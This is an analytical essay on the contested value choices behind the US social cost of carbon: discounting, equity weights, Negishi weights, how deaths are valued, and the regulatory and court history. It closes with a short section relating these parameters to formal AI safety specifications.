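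Challenging rules one at a time is slower and more expensive than a single suit against the estimates, because opponents have to comment on each rule and then sue over it, and the same estimates may influence dozens of rules. But it gives judges an actual decision to examine, along with the agency's reasons for it.

### Comments and expert review

The working group's estimates were not a regulation, so the duty to take comments did not apply to them. The White House budget office invited comments anyway in late 2013, after the central price had jumped. When the working group responded in 2015, it kept its three discount rates but asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine how to update its methods.

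In *Valuing Climate Damages*, published in January 2017, the National Academies recommended replacing constant discount rates with the Ramsey formula, applied separately to each simulated path of economic growth. They advised the working group to choose three pairs of values for δ and η, to give a low, a central and a high near-term rate, and to report a price for each.

President Trump disbanded the working group two months later, so the advice had no immediate effect on the official price, but it did help decide *California v. Bernhardt*. The Academies had concluded that existing models could not credibly calculate damage to the United States alone, partly because they left out effects that spread from other countries. Gonzalez Rogers cited this against BLM, which had promised to take the Academies' recommendations into account in a later estimate and then largely ignored them.

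The EPA adopted the discounting method in its 2023 estimate. Readers can now look up the δ and η behind each near-term rate. But the Academies did not settle the central rate, and the EPA chose 2 percent itself.

The EPA also put its estimate through more outside review than the working group's first estimates had received. It released a draft in 2022 with a proposed rule on methane from oil and gas operations, took public comments, and commissioned an external peer review. The central estimate was $190 per ton of carbon dioxide in both the draft and final versions. Reviewers could check whether the EPA had applied the evidence on interest rates correctly, but their expertise could not settle whether a government should base its treatment of later generations on interest rates at all.

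Comments could also fail completely. After President Trump withdrew the working group's estimates in 2017, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and other groups urged NHTSA to use a central estimate of worldwide damage at a discount rate of 3 percent or lower. The agency's proposal the next year did not include worldwide damage even as a test.

### Who took part

Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, but few people can comment usefully on a carbon price. States, carmakers, members of Congress, private individuals and others submitted comments to NHTSA before its 2006 rule. When the Ninth Circuit explained why NHTSA should have priced carbon, it relied on a handful of submissions from national environmental and scientific organizations that could cite peer-reviewed values per ton.

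NHTSA misreported Environmental Defense's recommendation of $50 per ton of carbon as $50 per ton of carbon dioxide. The error overstated the recommendation by a factor of 3.67 and made the range of suggested values look wider than it was. The judges corrected the error in a footnote.

The same few kinds of organization appear on both sides of the later disputes. The Chamber of Commerce, the Mercatus Center, equipment manufacturers and Republican attorneys general argued against the worldwide prices or the rules that used them. California, NRDC, EDF and New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity defended them. The Climate Litigation Database's *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States Department of Energy* lists the Institute as a supporter of the Energy Department in that case. All of these organizations had lawyers, and most could hire economists or use their work.

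The experts were an even smaller group. Maureen Cropper, who wrote the 2014 paper on declining discount rates with twelve other economists, co-chaired the National Academies committee with Richard Newell. Newell and another member, William Pizer, later published the discounting rule that the EPA used in 2023. All three were well qualified, but Newell and Pizer had advised on the method and then supplied it.

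Most of the people with the largest stake in the discount rate have not been born, so others had to argue for them. Anyone who did so in court had to show an injury of their own. The groups in the *High Country* case could challenge the missing carbon price because their members used the forest that Arch Coal wanted to explore.

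## Value choices in the same models that drew little public attention

Besides choosing a discount rate, anyone who builds a carbon-cost model must decide how to weigh effects on rich people against effects on poor people, likely outcomes against unlikely disasters, and goods with a market price against goods without one. Economists have argued about all of these choices in journals, but the public has heard much less about them than about discounting.

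Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, examined how researchers had handled these choices in 515 studies, each with its own estimate of the social cost of carbon. The data came from a later version of the collection that Tol described in *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon* (2024). They counted how many studies varied the discount rate and how many used equity weights, which count poorer people's losses for more:

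| Practice | Earlier studies | Later studies |
|---|---|---|
| Results at several discount rates | about 60% (2000s) | under half (2015 to 2025) |
| Equity weights | almost 40% (2000 to 2005) | under 5% (2020 to 2025) |

Even after the Stern–Nordhaus dispute, more than half of the recent studies used a single discount rate, so their readers cannot see how much the social cost of carbon depends on it. The paper's introduction puts the share at "nearly half", so the split is probably close to even. The use of equity weights fell much more steeply. The counts do not show why, since an economist who leaves out weights may have rejected them or never considered them.

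Zito Guerriero and colleagues criticize an inconsistency, though they do not recommend particular values. When discounting the future, most economists assume that an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. They do not assume this when comparing people alive at the same time, or good and bad outcomes for the same generation.

### Equity weights

An equity weight depends on a person's income, a reference income and η, the elasticity of marginal utility:

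weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

Suppose climate change costs two people $100 each, and one has an income of $60,000 while the other has $20,000. Without weighting, the total loss is $200. If the richer person's income is the reference, the poorer person's loss has a weight of 3 when η = 1, and the total is $400. When η = 1.4, the weight is about 4.7 and the total is about $566.

In its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House budget office allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income and suggested η = 1.4. In *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon*, Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) applied that value country by country in the GIVE model, with American income as the reference. They kept δ and η unchanged elsewhere in the model to isolate the effect of the weights. With η = 1.4 in the weights, the social cost of carbon rose nearly eightfold.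 Values from 1 to 1.5 raised it by a factor of about four to ten, and η = 2 raised it by a factor of more than 25.

Weighting raises the price so much because the median American income is above the 90th percentile of world incomes, which gives more than 90 percent of people a weight above one. At η = 1.4, the weighted price ranges from $400 per ton of carbon dioxide when δ is 1.5 percent to more than $1,300 when δ is 0.1 percent. The EPA's unweighted price was $190.

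In an unweighted model, a higher η usually lowers the carbon price. When weights are added, the price falls at first as η rises from zero, then climbs as losses in poor countries start to count for more. Someone who chooses a high η because they favor redistribution therefore no longer has to accept a low carbon price.

The eightfold increase depends on the American reference income. A lower reference income would shrink every weight, and a low enough one could make the weighted price smaller than the unweighted price. But changing the reference scales every weight by the same factor, so it cannot change whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs as long as an agency weights both in the same way. Americans pay most of the cost of American regulations, so an American reference keeps costs and benefits comparable.

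Other models show a smaller effect. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. Equity weights more than doubled the social cost of carbon on average, the largest effect of the nine structural features tested. Yet the weights accounted for only 3 percent of the variance between estimates that the statistical model explained, while discounting accounted for 25 percent. Zito Guerriero and colleagues mistakenly cite the 25 percent as a share of all the variance.

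A feature can have a large effect and still explain little of the variance if few studies use it. A weight that doubles the price wherever it appears creates only about a fifth as much variance if 5 percent of studies use it as it would if half did. The discount rate therefore stands out in such a comparison partly because economists vary it more often.

Leaving equity weights out is a choice, and some governments have included them. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite a 2002 British government paper and 2007 guidance from Germany's environment agency as official uses. According to Prest and colleagues, Germany still used the weights for its official carbon price in 2024, and Britain still allowed them in cost-benefit analysis. The US government had never used them in such an analysis. The 2023 circular made its new discount rate mandatory but the weights optional, and gave little guidance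 on when to apply them. During the circular's roughly 14 months in force, the discount rate received much more attention than the weights.

### The compensation defense

Analysts usually justify leaving the weights out with the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which approves a policy if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. If a policy brings one group $100 and costs another $60, the winners could hand over $60 and keep $40. An analyst can therefore add up dollars without judging whose dollars matter more.

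Zito Guerriero and colleagues report the economist Amartya Sen's objection, made in 2000, to justifying a policy on the grounds that its winners could compensate its losers. Sen argued that this criterion is either redundant or wrong. If the winners do compensate the losers, everybody is better off, and the policy needs no special criterion to justify it. If they do not, the policy harms some people for the benefit of others, which Sen considered unacceptable.

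The philosopher John Broome (2024) also describes a logical problem with the criterion in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that it can rank one state of the economy above a second and also rank the second above the first. Scitovsky proposed a repair, but Terence Gorman showed in 1955 that the repaired version can rank one state above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

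The defense is more plausible inside one country, where a government could tax the winners and pay the losers. No government can do this for both American drivers and farmers in Niger. The Paris Agreement provides for payments to poorer countries, but Zito Guerriero and colleagues doubt that these will be large enough to justify ignoring the weights.

### Negishi weights

Some integrated assessment models divide the world into regions and search for the policy that maximizes total welfare. Left alone, such a model recommends moving money from rich regions to poor ones until their incomes are equal, because each dollar adds more welfare in a poor region. Many modellers prevent this with Negishi weights, a technique adapted from the economist Takashi Negishi. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, describes the procedure:

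1. The modeller runs the model with no trade or transfers between regions.
2. For each period, the modeller calculates how much welfare an extra dollar would add in each region, and uses the inverse as that region's weight.
3. The modeller runs the model again with these weights fixed.

Suppose people consume $40,000 a year in one region and $4,000 in another, and η = 1. An extra dollar adds 1/40,000 of a unit of welfare in the rich region and 1/4,000 in the poor one. The Negishi weights are then 40,000 and 4,000, which make an extra dollar count equally in both places. But they also make the welfare of a person in the rich region count ten times as much as that of a person in the poor one, or a hundred times as much if η = 2.

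Equity weights make a poor person's dollar count for more than a rich person's, and Negishi weights remove that difference. A model that adds up unweighted dollars from every country also treats those dollars as equal, without calculating any weights.

Modellers gave a practical reason for using the weights. Without them, one team wrote, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". A model whose best policy is to equalize world incomes is of little use to negotiators who cannot do that. But a modeller could forbid transfers between regions and still count losses in poor regions more heavily. Lang (2024), in *Welfare-Maximizing Climate Policy and the Role of Climate Finance*, accounted for inequality in RICE, a regional version of DICE, and found that global emissions were then lower under the best policy.

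*Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon 2026) questions whether Negishi weights can keep climate policy separate from inequality. It shows that different welfare weights correspond to different property rights, from a right to pollute to a right to be free of pollution. Because climate change and climate policy themselves make some regions richer and others poorer, separating climate policy from inequality does not lead to a single efficient outcome.

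In 2010, Stanton judged the weights "virtually unknown to most model users". The modellers had published them, but described them in phrases such as equalizing the "shadow price of capital", which few people outside economics would recognize as a statement about rich and poor. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) notes that comparatively few studies have explored regional weights, although economists have long known how sensitive carbon prices are to discounting. The weights appear only in regional models that maximize welfare, so they did not affect the EPA's price of $190.

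### The value of a death

According to Broome, deaths account for more than half of the EPA's 2023 estimate of the social cost of carbon. To put a price on a death, economists ask how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life.

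People with less money can pay less to reduce their risk of dying, and the EPA assumed that the value of preventing a death is proportional to a country's income per person. Broome calculates that one death in Switzerland therefore counts about as much as 20 in Bangladesh. In *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, Bressler (2025) finds that one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger. He expects 83 percent of the deaths from an extra ton of emissions to occur in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where the EPA's method values them least.

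Bressler calculated the price of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 in four ways, with the same projected deaths and other physical damage each time:

| Method | Price | Multiple of the EPA method |
|---|---|---|
| EPA method: value of a death proportional to national income | $237 | 1 |
| Every death valued at the world average | $380 | 1.6 |
| Income weights on all losses, including deaths | $3,567 | 15 |
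| Income weights plus extra priority for the worse off | $11,839 | 50 |

Zito Guerriero and colleagues attribute the fiftyfold increase to equity weights, but in Bressler's paper ordinary income weights multiply the price by about 15. Reaching a factor of 50 also requires prioritarianism, an ethical view that gives extra importance to the welfare of people who are badly off. Bressler knows of no government that uses prioritarianism in cost-benefit analysis.

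Bressler concludes that how lives are valued now affects the social cost of carbon more than discounting does. In his model, switching from Nordhaus's δ and η to Stern's quadruples that cost. Valuing all deaths equally has a smaller effect, so his conclusion holds only for people who also consider weighting other losses by income.

The EPA already values all American deaths equally, although rich Americans would pay more than poor ones to reduce a risk. Applying the same practice to the whole world gives the $380 price. Broome objects to equalizing only the value of deaths, because this would rank safety above food or housing for poor people who might prefer them. He would choose weights that make lives roughly equal in value and apply them to everything else too. Bressler and Heal also prefer full weighting because it covers all losses.

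The EPA argued that its figures describe what people are willing to pay, not what their lives are worth. Broome finds this unconvincing, since a risk of death is bad only because death is bad. An agency that adds these figures together to decide which policy is best treats one death in Switzerland as 20 times as bad as one in Bangladesh.

This choice did once cause a major public dispute. In 1995 a report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) suggested that the value of a statistical life was roughly proportional to national income. Governments of poor countries objected to the implication that one American life was worth about 20 Indian lives. After several months they won a change to the summary for policymakers, but the passage in the main report stayed the same. Broome thinks the passage was meant only to report what people would pay, and that it left room for later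 adjustments. In 2001 the IPCC recommended using the same value in every country.

The same assumption then entered US policy almost unnoticed. FUND, one of the three models used to set the federal prices from 2010, valued deaths according to income in each of its 16 regions. Bressler found that the Interagency Working Group used the model unchanged and did not mention this assumption in its 2016 and 2021 documents. Deaths made up only a small part of the damage FUND estimated, so the effect on the official price was probably small.

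The EPA discussed the choice at length in 2023. When NPR (2023) reported on it that February, the agency declined to answer questions. A version of the story on the public radio station KUNR (2023) said the government was counting climate deaths abroad for the first time, although FUND had counted them for years. A week later, the Revolving Door Project's *The Value of a Human Life, According to Economists* (2023) said the story had "largely slipped under the radar".

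### Treating risk neutrally

An analyst is risk-neutral if a scenario counts only in proportion to its probability. A risk-averse analyst gives more weight to losses in scenarios where people are already poor. The difference can be large. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and people have an income of $100,000 in one and $25,000 in the other. An extra ton does $10 of damage in the rich future and $50 in the poor one. The risk-neutral average is $30. With η = 1 and the average income of $62,500 as the reference, the weights are 0.625 and 2.5, and the average becomes

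0.5 × 0.625 × $10 + 0.5 × 2.5 × $50 ≈ $66

If the $50 of damage occurs in the rich future instead, the weighted average is about $28, slightly below the risk-neutral average. Cost of Carbon's *Responses to Misguided Concerns*, an advocacy page, reports broad agreement among experts that uncertainty is a reason for higher carbon prices, partly because of risk aversion. Risk aversion supports a higher price if the worst damage would fall on poor people, but it may not if damage is largest in very rich futures.

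The EPA's 2023 estimate is only partly risk neutral. Its final price is a plain average across simulations, but its growth-linked discount rates give damage more weight in poorer futures, which is a form of risk aversion. Zito Guerriero and colleagues describe risk neutrality as common practice and include the estimate as an example.

The effect of how models treat risk is less clear than the effects of the other choices. Moore and colleagues attribute 1 percent of the explained variance to Epstein–Zin preferences, a method that separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. As with equity weights, a small share of the variance does not mean that the effect is small. The latest version of DICE, presented in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024), adds ways to account for risk that investors cannot diversify away.

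An analyst so cautious that they consider only the worst possible outcome in effect sets η to infinity. Critics object that this approach ignores nearly certain harms and gives no guidance when pandemics, nuclear war and climate change all have terrible worst cases.

### Damage without a price

Some gaps in the damage estimates exist because scientists cannot yet predict the physical effect, and others because nobody has agreed on a price, as with the loss of a species or a landscape. When there is no agreed price, modellers have to decide whether a rough figure is better than none, which depends partly on how much they think the loss matters.

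Officials disclosed this weakness more openly than the others. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *Joint Comments on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* quotes the working group's 2021 admission that its values "likely underestimate societal damages". EPA's 2024 presentation, *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon and Other Greenhouse Gases*, described all such prices as partial measures. According to JD Supra's summary of their letter, the outside reviewers of the 2023 estimate found the work solid but thought it left out a lot. Readers could therefore learn that the price was probably too low, but not by how much.

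Estimates for single categories suggest the gap could be large. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bastien-Olvera and colleagues, which found that including harm to the oceans nearly doubles the social cost of carbon.

A model can also include natural losses but treat them as easy to replace. If the economy produces more cars every year but no more coral reefs, each remaining reef may become more valuable relative to a car. Many models ignore this and assume that enough extra consumption makes up for any loss of nature. Moore and colleagues find that limiting this substitution raises the social cost of carbon by about 50 percent.

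For the working-paper version of the same study, Moore and colleagues surveyed 176 researchers who had published carbon-cost estimates and received 48 full responses. On average, respondents put the published price at $60 per ton of carbon dioxide and their own best estimate at $142. They attributed about two-thirds of the difference to the structure of the models, particularly how they treat goods without a market price, and about a third to discounting and the damage functions.

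According to Bressler, the older models either did not specify how much of their damage came from deaths due to heat and cold or projected very little, partly because they relied on outdated studies. In the latest models, these deaths make up 50 to 80 percent of the damage when valued by the EPA's method.

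## Why the discount rate was noticed: competing explanations

Economists, officials and campaigners argued about the discount rate for two decades but paid much less attention to equity weights, which can also raise the social cost of carbon several-fold. Six features of the discount rate might explain the difference. It greatly affects the social cost of carbon, it has an everyday meaning, and outsiders could rerun an open model with a different rate. Experts of equal standing disagreed about it, the law required agencies to give reasons for it, and organized interests stood to gain or lose from it.

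A feature explains more if the neglected choices lacked it. The table compares the discount rate with equity weights, and with the choice between counting worldwide damage and counting only US damage, which also ended up in court:

| Feature | Discount rate | Worldwide or US damage | Equity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the price several-fold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has an everyday meaning | Yes | Yes | Partly |
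| Outsiders could rerun a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leading experts published rival results | Yes | Some | Few |
| US guidance covered it | Yes | Yes | Only from 2023 to 2025, as an option |
| Organized interests fought over it | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

### A large effect and an everyday meaning

Equity weights show that a parameter can have a large effect without attracting much attention, though some economists write as if only the discount rate mattered. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) argues that anyone who has settled on a discount rate hardly needs a model to estimate the carbon price. He attributes the gap between Nordhaus's $11 a ton and the price of over $200 that he considers consistent with Stern's policies mainly to discounting. He does not say whether these are tons of carbon or of carbon dioxide. The Stern Review's price was $311 per ton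 of carbon, or about $85 per ton of carbon dioxide, so the gap may be closer to eightfold than eighteenfold.

The choice of model also matters more than Pindyck suggests. In *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, Metcalf and Stock (2015) note that lowering the rate from 5 to 3 percent nearly quadrupled the 2013 federal price. But they find the differences between the three federal models "particularly striking", as FUND's estimates are well below the others. They also cite a National Research Council committee that in 2009 put the price from $1 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, depending on the discount rate and the severity of damage.

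The discount rate stood out because officials displayed its effect. The Interagency Working Group published a separate price for each rate but none with equity weights, so anyone who wanted to know the weights' effect had to find an academic paper.

The discount rate is also easy to explain to people who have had a savings account. A magazine article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of spending $10 trillion today to prevent $100 trillion of damage in 100 years. At 2 percent, the damage is worth about $14 trillion now and the spending is worthwhile, while at 3 percent it is worth $5 trillion and the spending is not. Mercatus Center's *What Is vs. What Should Be In Climate Policy* uses lives instead, counting 10,000 lives saved in 100 years as 3,700 today at 1 percent and as about one at 7 percent. Anyone with a calculator can check that the second figure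 should be about 12.

An equity weight takes longer to explain than a discount rate, because it depends on η and two incomes and differs from person to person. But being easy to explain does not keep people interested in an issue for long. In 1995 governments of poor countries easily understood that an IPCC report valued lives in their countries much less than lives in rich ones, and they protested. FUND then valued deaths by income for years, with little public reaction.

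The discount rate is also easier to argue about because economists tend to use the same few values. *Meta-emulation* (2025), an analysis of 14,152 published estimates from 446 papers, finds that their values of δ cluster around 0, 1, 1.5 and 3 percent. Nordhaus has used both 1.5 and 3 percent.

People can even blame a well-known parameter for changes it did not cause. The Cato Institute article lists official prices of $42 under Obama, $7 or less under Trump and $190 under Biden, and attributes much of the change to discount rates. But the fall to $7 came entirely from counting only US damage.

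### Open models and rival experts

Nordhaus could put Stern's values into DICE because he had built the model, and others could repeat the test because he had published it. Pindyck complains that many integrated assessment models are large and sometimes poorly documented, so having a published model was an advantage. It helped critics prove the discount rate's effect, but it does not explain why they examined the discount rate. Researchers have since run RICE and GIVE with weights for inequality and found large effects, without starting a comparable dispute. Weitzman also made his version of the criticism without needing a computer model.

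Disagreement among experts is a better explanation of how the dispute began. Stern and Nordhaus, both prominent economists, used the same kind of model but gave governments incompatible advice. A minister did not need to understand discounting to see that at least one of them had to be wrong. Equity weights never produced such a public contest. Sen and Broome objected to economists' reasons for leaving the weights out, but few economists published an equity-weighted carbon price for others to dispute.

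The disagreement about discounting has also lasted. *Discounting the Distant Future* (Heal, Kaufman and Millner, 2023) reports that the highest and lowest values surveyed experts put on a payoff in 100 years differ by a factor of 500,000, which corresponds to a gap of about 13 percentage points in their discount rates. But more than three-quarters of the same experts found a rate of 2 percent acceptable.

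Metcalf and Stock expect new data to improve estimates of climate damage, but they doubt that economists will settle the discount rate soon, because the two sides hold different philosophies. This helps explain why the argument continued, but many neglected choices are just as philosophical. For example, data can't settle how much more a dollar should count for a farmer in Niger than for an American driver.

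### Legal guidance and organized interests

The Stern Review was British and appeared three years before the United States had a common carbon price, so American law did not start the dispute. But US guidance probably did much to keep it going. Circular A-4 named default rates, which opponents could quote against an agency that used another rate. They could also use its distinction between domestic and international effects to dispute which damages an agency counted.

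The circular gave agencies no formula for equity weights until 2023, and even then the weights were optional. Noah Kaufman, an economist who worked on the Biden administration's carbon price, explains in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* that officials had a procedural reason to leave the weights out. The administration had noted that they would make the carbon price inconsistent with the rest of an agency's cost-benefit analysis, which counted every dollar equally.

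Organized interests had less at stake in the early years than their arguments suggest. Metcalf and Stock wrote in 2015 that, to their knowledge, the carbon price had never determined the outcome of a major regulation. Energy savings alone usually justified the efficiency rules. Under the Clean Power Plan, the health benefits of cleaner air would have exceeded the costs even at a carbon price of zero. Companies and states could still expect the price to matter later. A 2014 Senate bill would have charged a carbon fee of $42 a ton, which its sponsors took from the official estimate.

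Wanting a higher or lower social cost of carbon does not explain why people fought over the discount rate in particular. Groups that wanted a high figure had more to gain from equity weights, which raised the estimate far more in the GIVE model than cutting the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent did. Yet New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity campaigned for the lower rate. Campaigners may have preferred a parameter that federal guidance already recognized and that many economists wanted to change.

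The most likely explanation is that rival experts drew attention to discounting and US guidance then kept it in every analysis. This explanation rests on a comparison of only a few choices. The possible causes also tend to occur together, because interest groups hire experts and experts influence the guidance, so we cannot tell from the record how much each contributed.

### Do formal models expose value judgments or hide them?

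The carbon dispute bears on a broader disagreement about formal models. Some researchers think that formal models expose judgments, because somebody has to state each one exactly. Others think that numbers give authority to judgments that few people can inspect.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the case for exposure. A manager who hires mostly men may lie about the reasons or not know them, but someone who builds a hiring algorithm has to tell it what to predict. In the paper's example, a real estate company trains its algorithm to find the applicants who will sell the most in their first year, and the algorithm selects fewer women. Experts working for the rejected applicants could retrain it to predict sales over two years. If the gap disappeared and the company's total sales hardly changed, the company would find its original objective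 hard to defend.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms also force people to choose between conflicting goals. If admitting more minority students would lower a college's average first-year grades, the algorithm shows by how much, and somebody then has to decide how large a drop is acceptable. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, similarly write that the need to state objectives "may expose policy trade-offs that had previously been implicit and obscured".

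Neither group thinks exposure happens automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make companies store their training data and algorithms and open them to examination. They warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect. Coyle and Weller write that some of the hardest problems are about organizations' accountability rather than technology. A post from Cambridge's Bennett School (2020) recommends that organizations state and justify what an algorithm optimizes, and set out how people can challenge its decisions.

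In *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, Nyrup (2022) gives three conditions for transparency: the right people can get the information, they can understand it, and whoever provides it knows about it and can put it into words. Disclosure about the carbon models failed the last two. Modellers published their Negishi weights but described them in terms few outsiders could follow. The working group ran FUND without mentioning that the model valued deaths by income, and its staff may not have thought of this as a choice.

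Nyrup also distinguishes the values that motivated a choice from the values it promotes in practice. The EPA explained that it derived its 2 percent rate from market interest rates, but a reader who worries about later generations will learn more from the estimates of the social cost of carbon at 1.5 and 2.5 percent.

A model can also make two goals seem to conflict when they need not. In *Disciplining deliberation*, Fazelpour argues that formal trade-offs in machine learning do not directly imply tensions between the underlying values. In the carbon models, for example, much of the apparent conflict between concern for the poor and concern for the future disappears once a modeller adds equity weights.

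Coyle doubts that exposing disagreements always helps. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, she argues that political compromises often work because nobody has to state the aim. Politicians can agree on the rules for an emergency loan scheme without agreeing on whether it should save jobs or get the money repaid, but anyone designing an algorithm for the scheme has to specify its aim.

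In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to set grades instead. The algorithm mostly reproduced each school's past results, so it lowered the grades of strong pupils at weak schools. It exempted small classes, which were common in private schools. The government had not announced beforehand that its aim was to prevent grade inflation, and it abandoned the results within days.

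The pupils could tell that the algorithm had harmed them without reading it, by comparing their grades with their teachers' predictions, and they could protest together. Nobody can identify the victims of a discount rate in this way, so the carbon dispute depended more on people who understood the models.

### The authority of numbers

The historian Theodore Porter made the best-known case for the other side in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that officials rely on numbers most when outsiders distrust their judgment, because following a calculation looks more impartial than making a decision.

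Pindyck thinks the carbon models give political opinions "a veneer of scientific legitimacy". By choosing a suitable discount rate, a modeller can get a price anywhere from a few dollars to several hundred dollars a ton, and the complexity of the model makes the result look like a discovery. He compares this with the *Limits to Growth* models of the 1970s, which predicted economic decline as natural resources ran out. Those models consisted of a few questionable propositions with growth rates attached, but people trusted them partly because they ran on a computer.

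Kaufman agrees that modellers can produce almost any price by replacing one reasonable assumption with another. He also worries that false precision about damage will weaken trust in climate science, where the evidence is much better. But he rejects the Trump administration's conclusion. Governments try to prevent nuclear war without pricing it, and he thinks they can regulate emissions the same way.

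Metcalf and Stock reply that regulators need some value, and that the alternatives to a model are harder to inspect. If a panel of experts announced a price, outsiders could not reproduce its reasoning. They prefer to set the carbon price through a process with published, replicable methods, expert review and regular updates. They note that attention to the official price had already led researchers to re-examine the damage functions, which Pindyck considered the weakest part of the models.

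Pindyck's own proposal is less far from this than it sounds. He would ask experts for the probabilities of a few catastrophes and put them into a very simple model. In his example, there is a 20 percent chance that output will be 10 percent lower in 50 years, a 10 percent chance that it will be 30 percent lower, and a 5 percent chance that it will be 50 percent lower. For every $100 of output in that year, the expected loss is

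0.2 × $10 + 0.1 × $30 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50

This is worth $3.74 today at a discount rate of 1.4 percent and 65 cents at 5 percent. The discount rate still has a large effect, as Pindyck acknowledges, but a reader can see every number that went into the result. The model is simple, but it leaves out ordinary damage from moderate warming.

Kaufman would abandon the price. He points to Britain, which in 2009 switched from basing its carbon values on estimates of damage to basing them on its emissions targets. Somebody still has to decide how much the present should sacrifice, but Britain put that judgment into a law, where voters can at least see the target. Kaufman concedes that the United States has no such law and may not get one soon.

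Publishing the discount rate may itself have encouraged officials to hide the judgment behind it. Heal, Kaufman and colleagues criticize the EPA for relying on market interest rates in its late 2022 draft estimate, but they sympathize with the agency. They write that agencies prefer not to seem influenced by ethics, especially when they expect lawsuits, and that it is easier to point to data. But only 5 percent of surveyed experts thought market data alone could settle a long-term discount rate. The EPA's approach fits Porter's account well, because the number was visible and opponents were likely to challenge it, which gave the agency a reason to present a partly ethical choice as a measurement.

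### How public the argument was

Surveys have asked the public how much later generations should count, but the answers depend heavily on the question. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) surveyed a representative sample of nearly 10,000 British adults. Participants chose among three policies that divided the benefits differently between their own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. Whether the question was about saving lives or preventing floods, only a minority chose the policy that was best for their own generation.

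Graham and colleagues also describe two American studies with opposite results. In one from 1994, the typical respondent considered one life saved today equal to six saved in 25 years or 45 saved in 100 years. Those answers imply yearly discount rates on lives of about 7.4 and 3.9 percent, far above the δ most economists use. In the other, from 2003, voters and students chose between saving 300 people in their own generation and saving 100 in each of three generations, and 80 percent chose the equal division. The results may differ because people care more about "your grandchildren's generation" than about strangers 100 years from now.

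Answers to questions about patience in general imply a lower carbon price. *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024) calculates what the price would be if a planner adopted the average attitudes to time and risk in each of 76 countries. The price for the median country is about $10 per ton of carbon, or $2.70 per ton of carbon dioxide. The average across 181 surveyed experts was $34.80 per ton of carbon. The model gives low prices for everyone, including $48.80 for Stern's values, so the comparison is more informative than the amounts. The model also assumes that people would treat later generations as they treat their own future, and the British answers give some reason to doubt this.

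None of these results shows that the public knew about the dispute, and polls on whether people have heard of the social cost of carbon are hard to find. The Institute for Energy Research, a think tank, complained that the general public had no idea how "flimsy and arbitrary" the models' foundations were. It used Pindyck's criticism of the models to argue against the official carbon price, although Pindyck thought the risk of catastrophe could justify strict limits on emissions.

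Most of those known to have argued about the rate were economists, officials, lawyers, state governments and advocacy groups. When President Trump ended federal use of the carbon price in 2025, the *New York Times* published an article on the reaction that, according to the Cato Institute, summarized the views of scientists, environmentalists and economists.

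## Parameters inside formal AI safety specifications

A formal safety specification for an AI system would contain several choices like those in the carbon models. Suppose a rule limits the chance that the system causes serious harm. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how large a chance to accept, how far ahead to look, and whether later harm counts for less. If the system can cause several kinds of harm, the writer also has to weigh them against each other. And where experts disagree about how the world works, someone has to decide how much credence to give each model of it.

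| Parameter in an AI specification | Nearest counterpart in the carbon models |
|---|---|
| Accepted probability of harm | None |
| Time horizon | The last year modelled, often 2300 |
| Discount factor for later harm | The discount rate |
| Weights between kinds of harm | Equity weights, the value of a death |
| Probabilities of rival world models | Averaging DICE, PAGE and FUND |

The first row has no counterpart because cost-benefit analysis sets no fixed limit on damage. It accepts any amount of damage if the benefits are larger.

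### Limits, baselines and horizons

Other industries already publish limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites American aviation guidance that the probability of a failure preventing safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator calls a risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

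These limits are hard to compare. An aircraft that flew nonstop for a year at the aviation limit would have about a 9 in a million chance of such a failure, but that limit applies to failures per aircraft and the other applies to deaths per plant. An AI developer would have to choose a unit too. A limit of one failure in a billion answers would allow about one failure a day in a system that gives a billion answers a day.

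Before anyone can limit harm, they have to decide what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition that compares each outcome with a "default utility", the level that is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Utility runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.6, when another would have left the patient at 0.8. If the default is 0.7, the recommendation caused harm. If the default is 0.5, it did not.

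The default could have the same effect as valuing deaths by national income. If "normal" means normal for the local hospital, patients at a poorly equipped hospital have a lower default, and the same bad advice might count as harm only to patients at better-equipped ones. Ammann mentions a different baseline, which is what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

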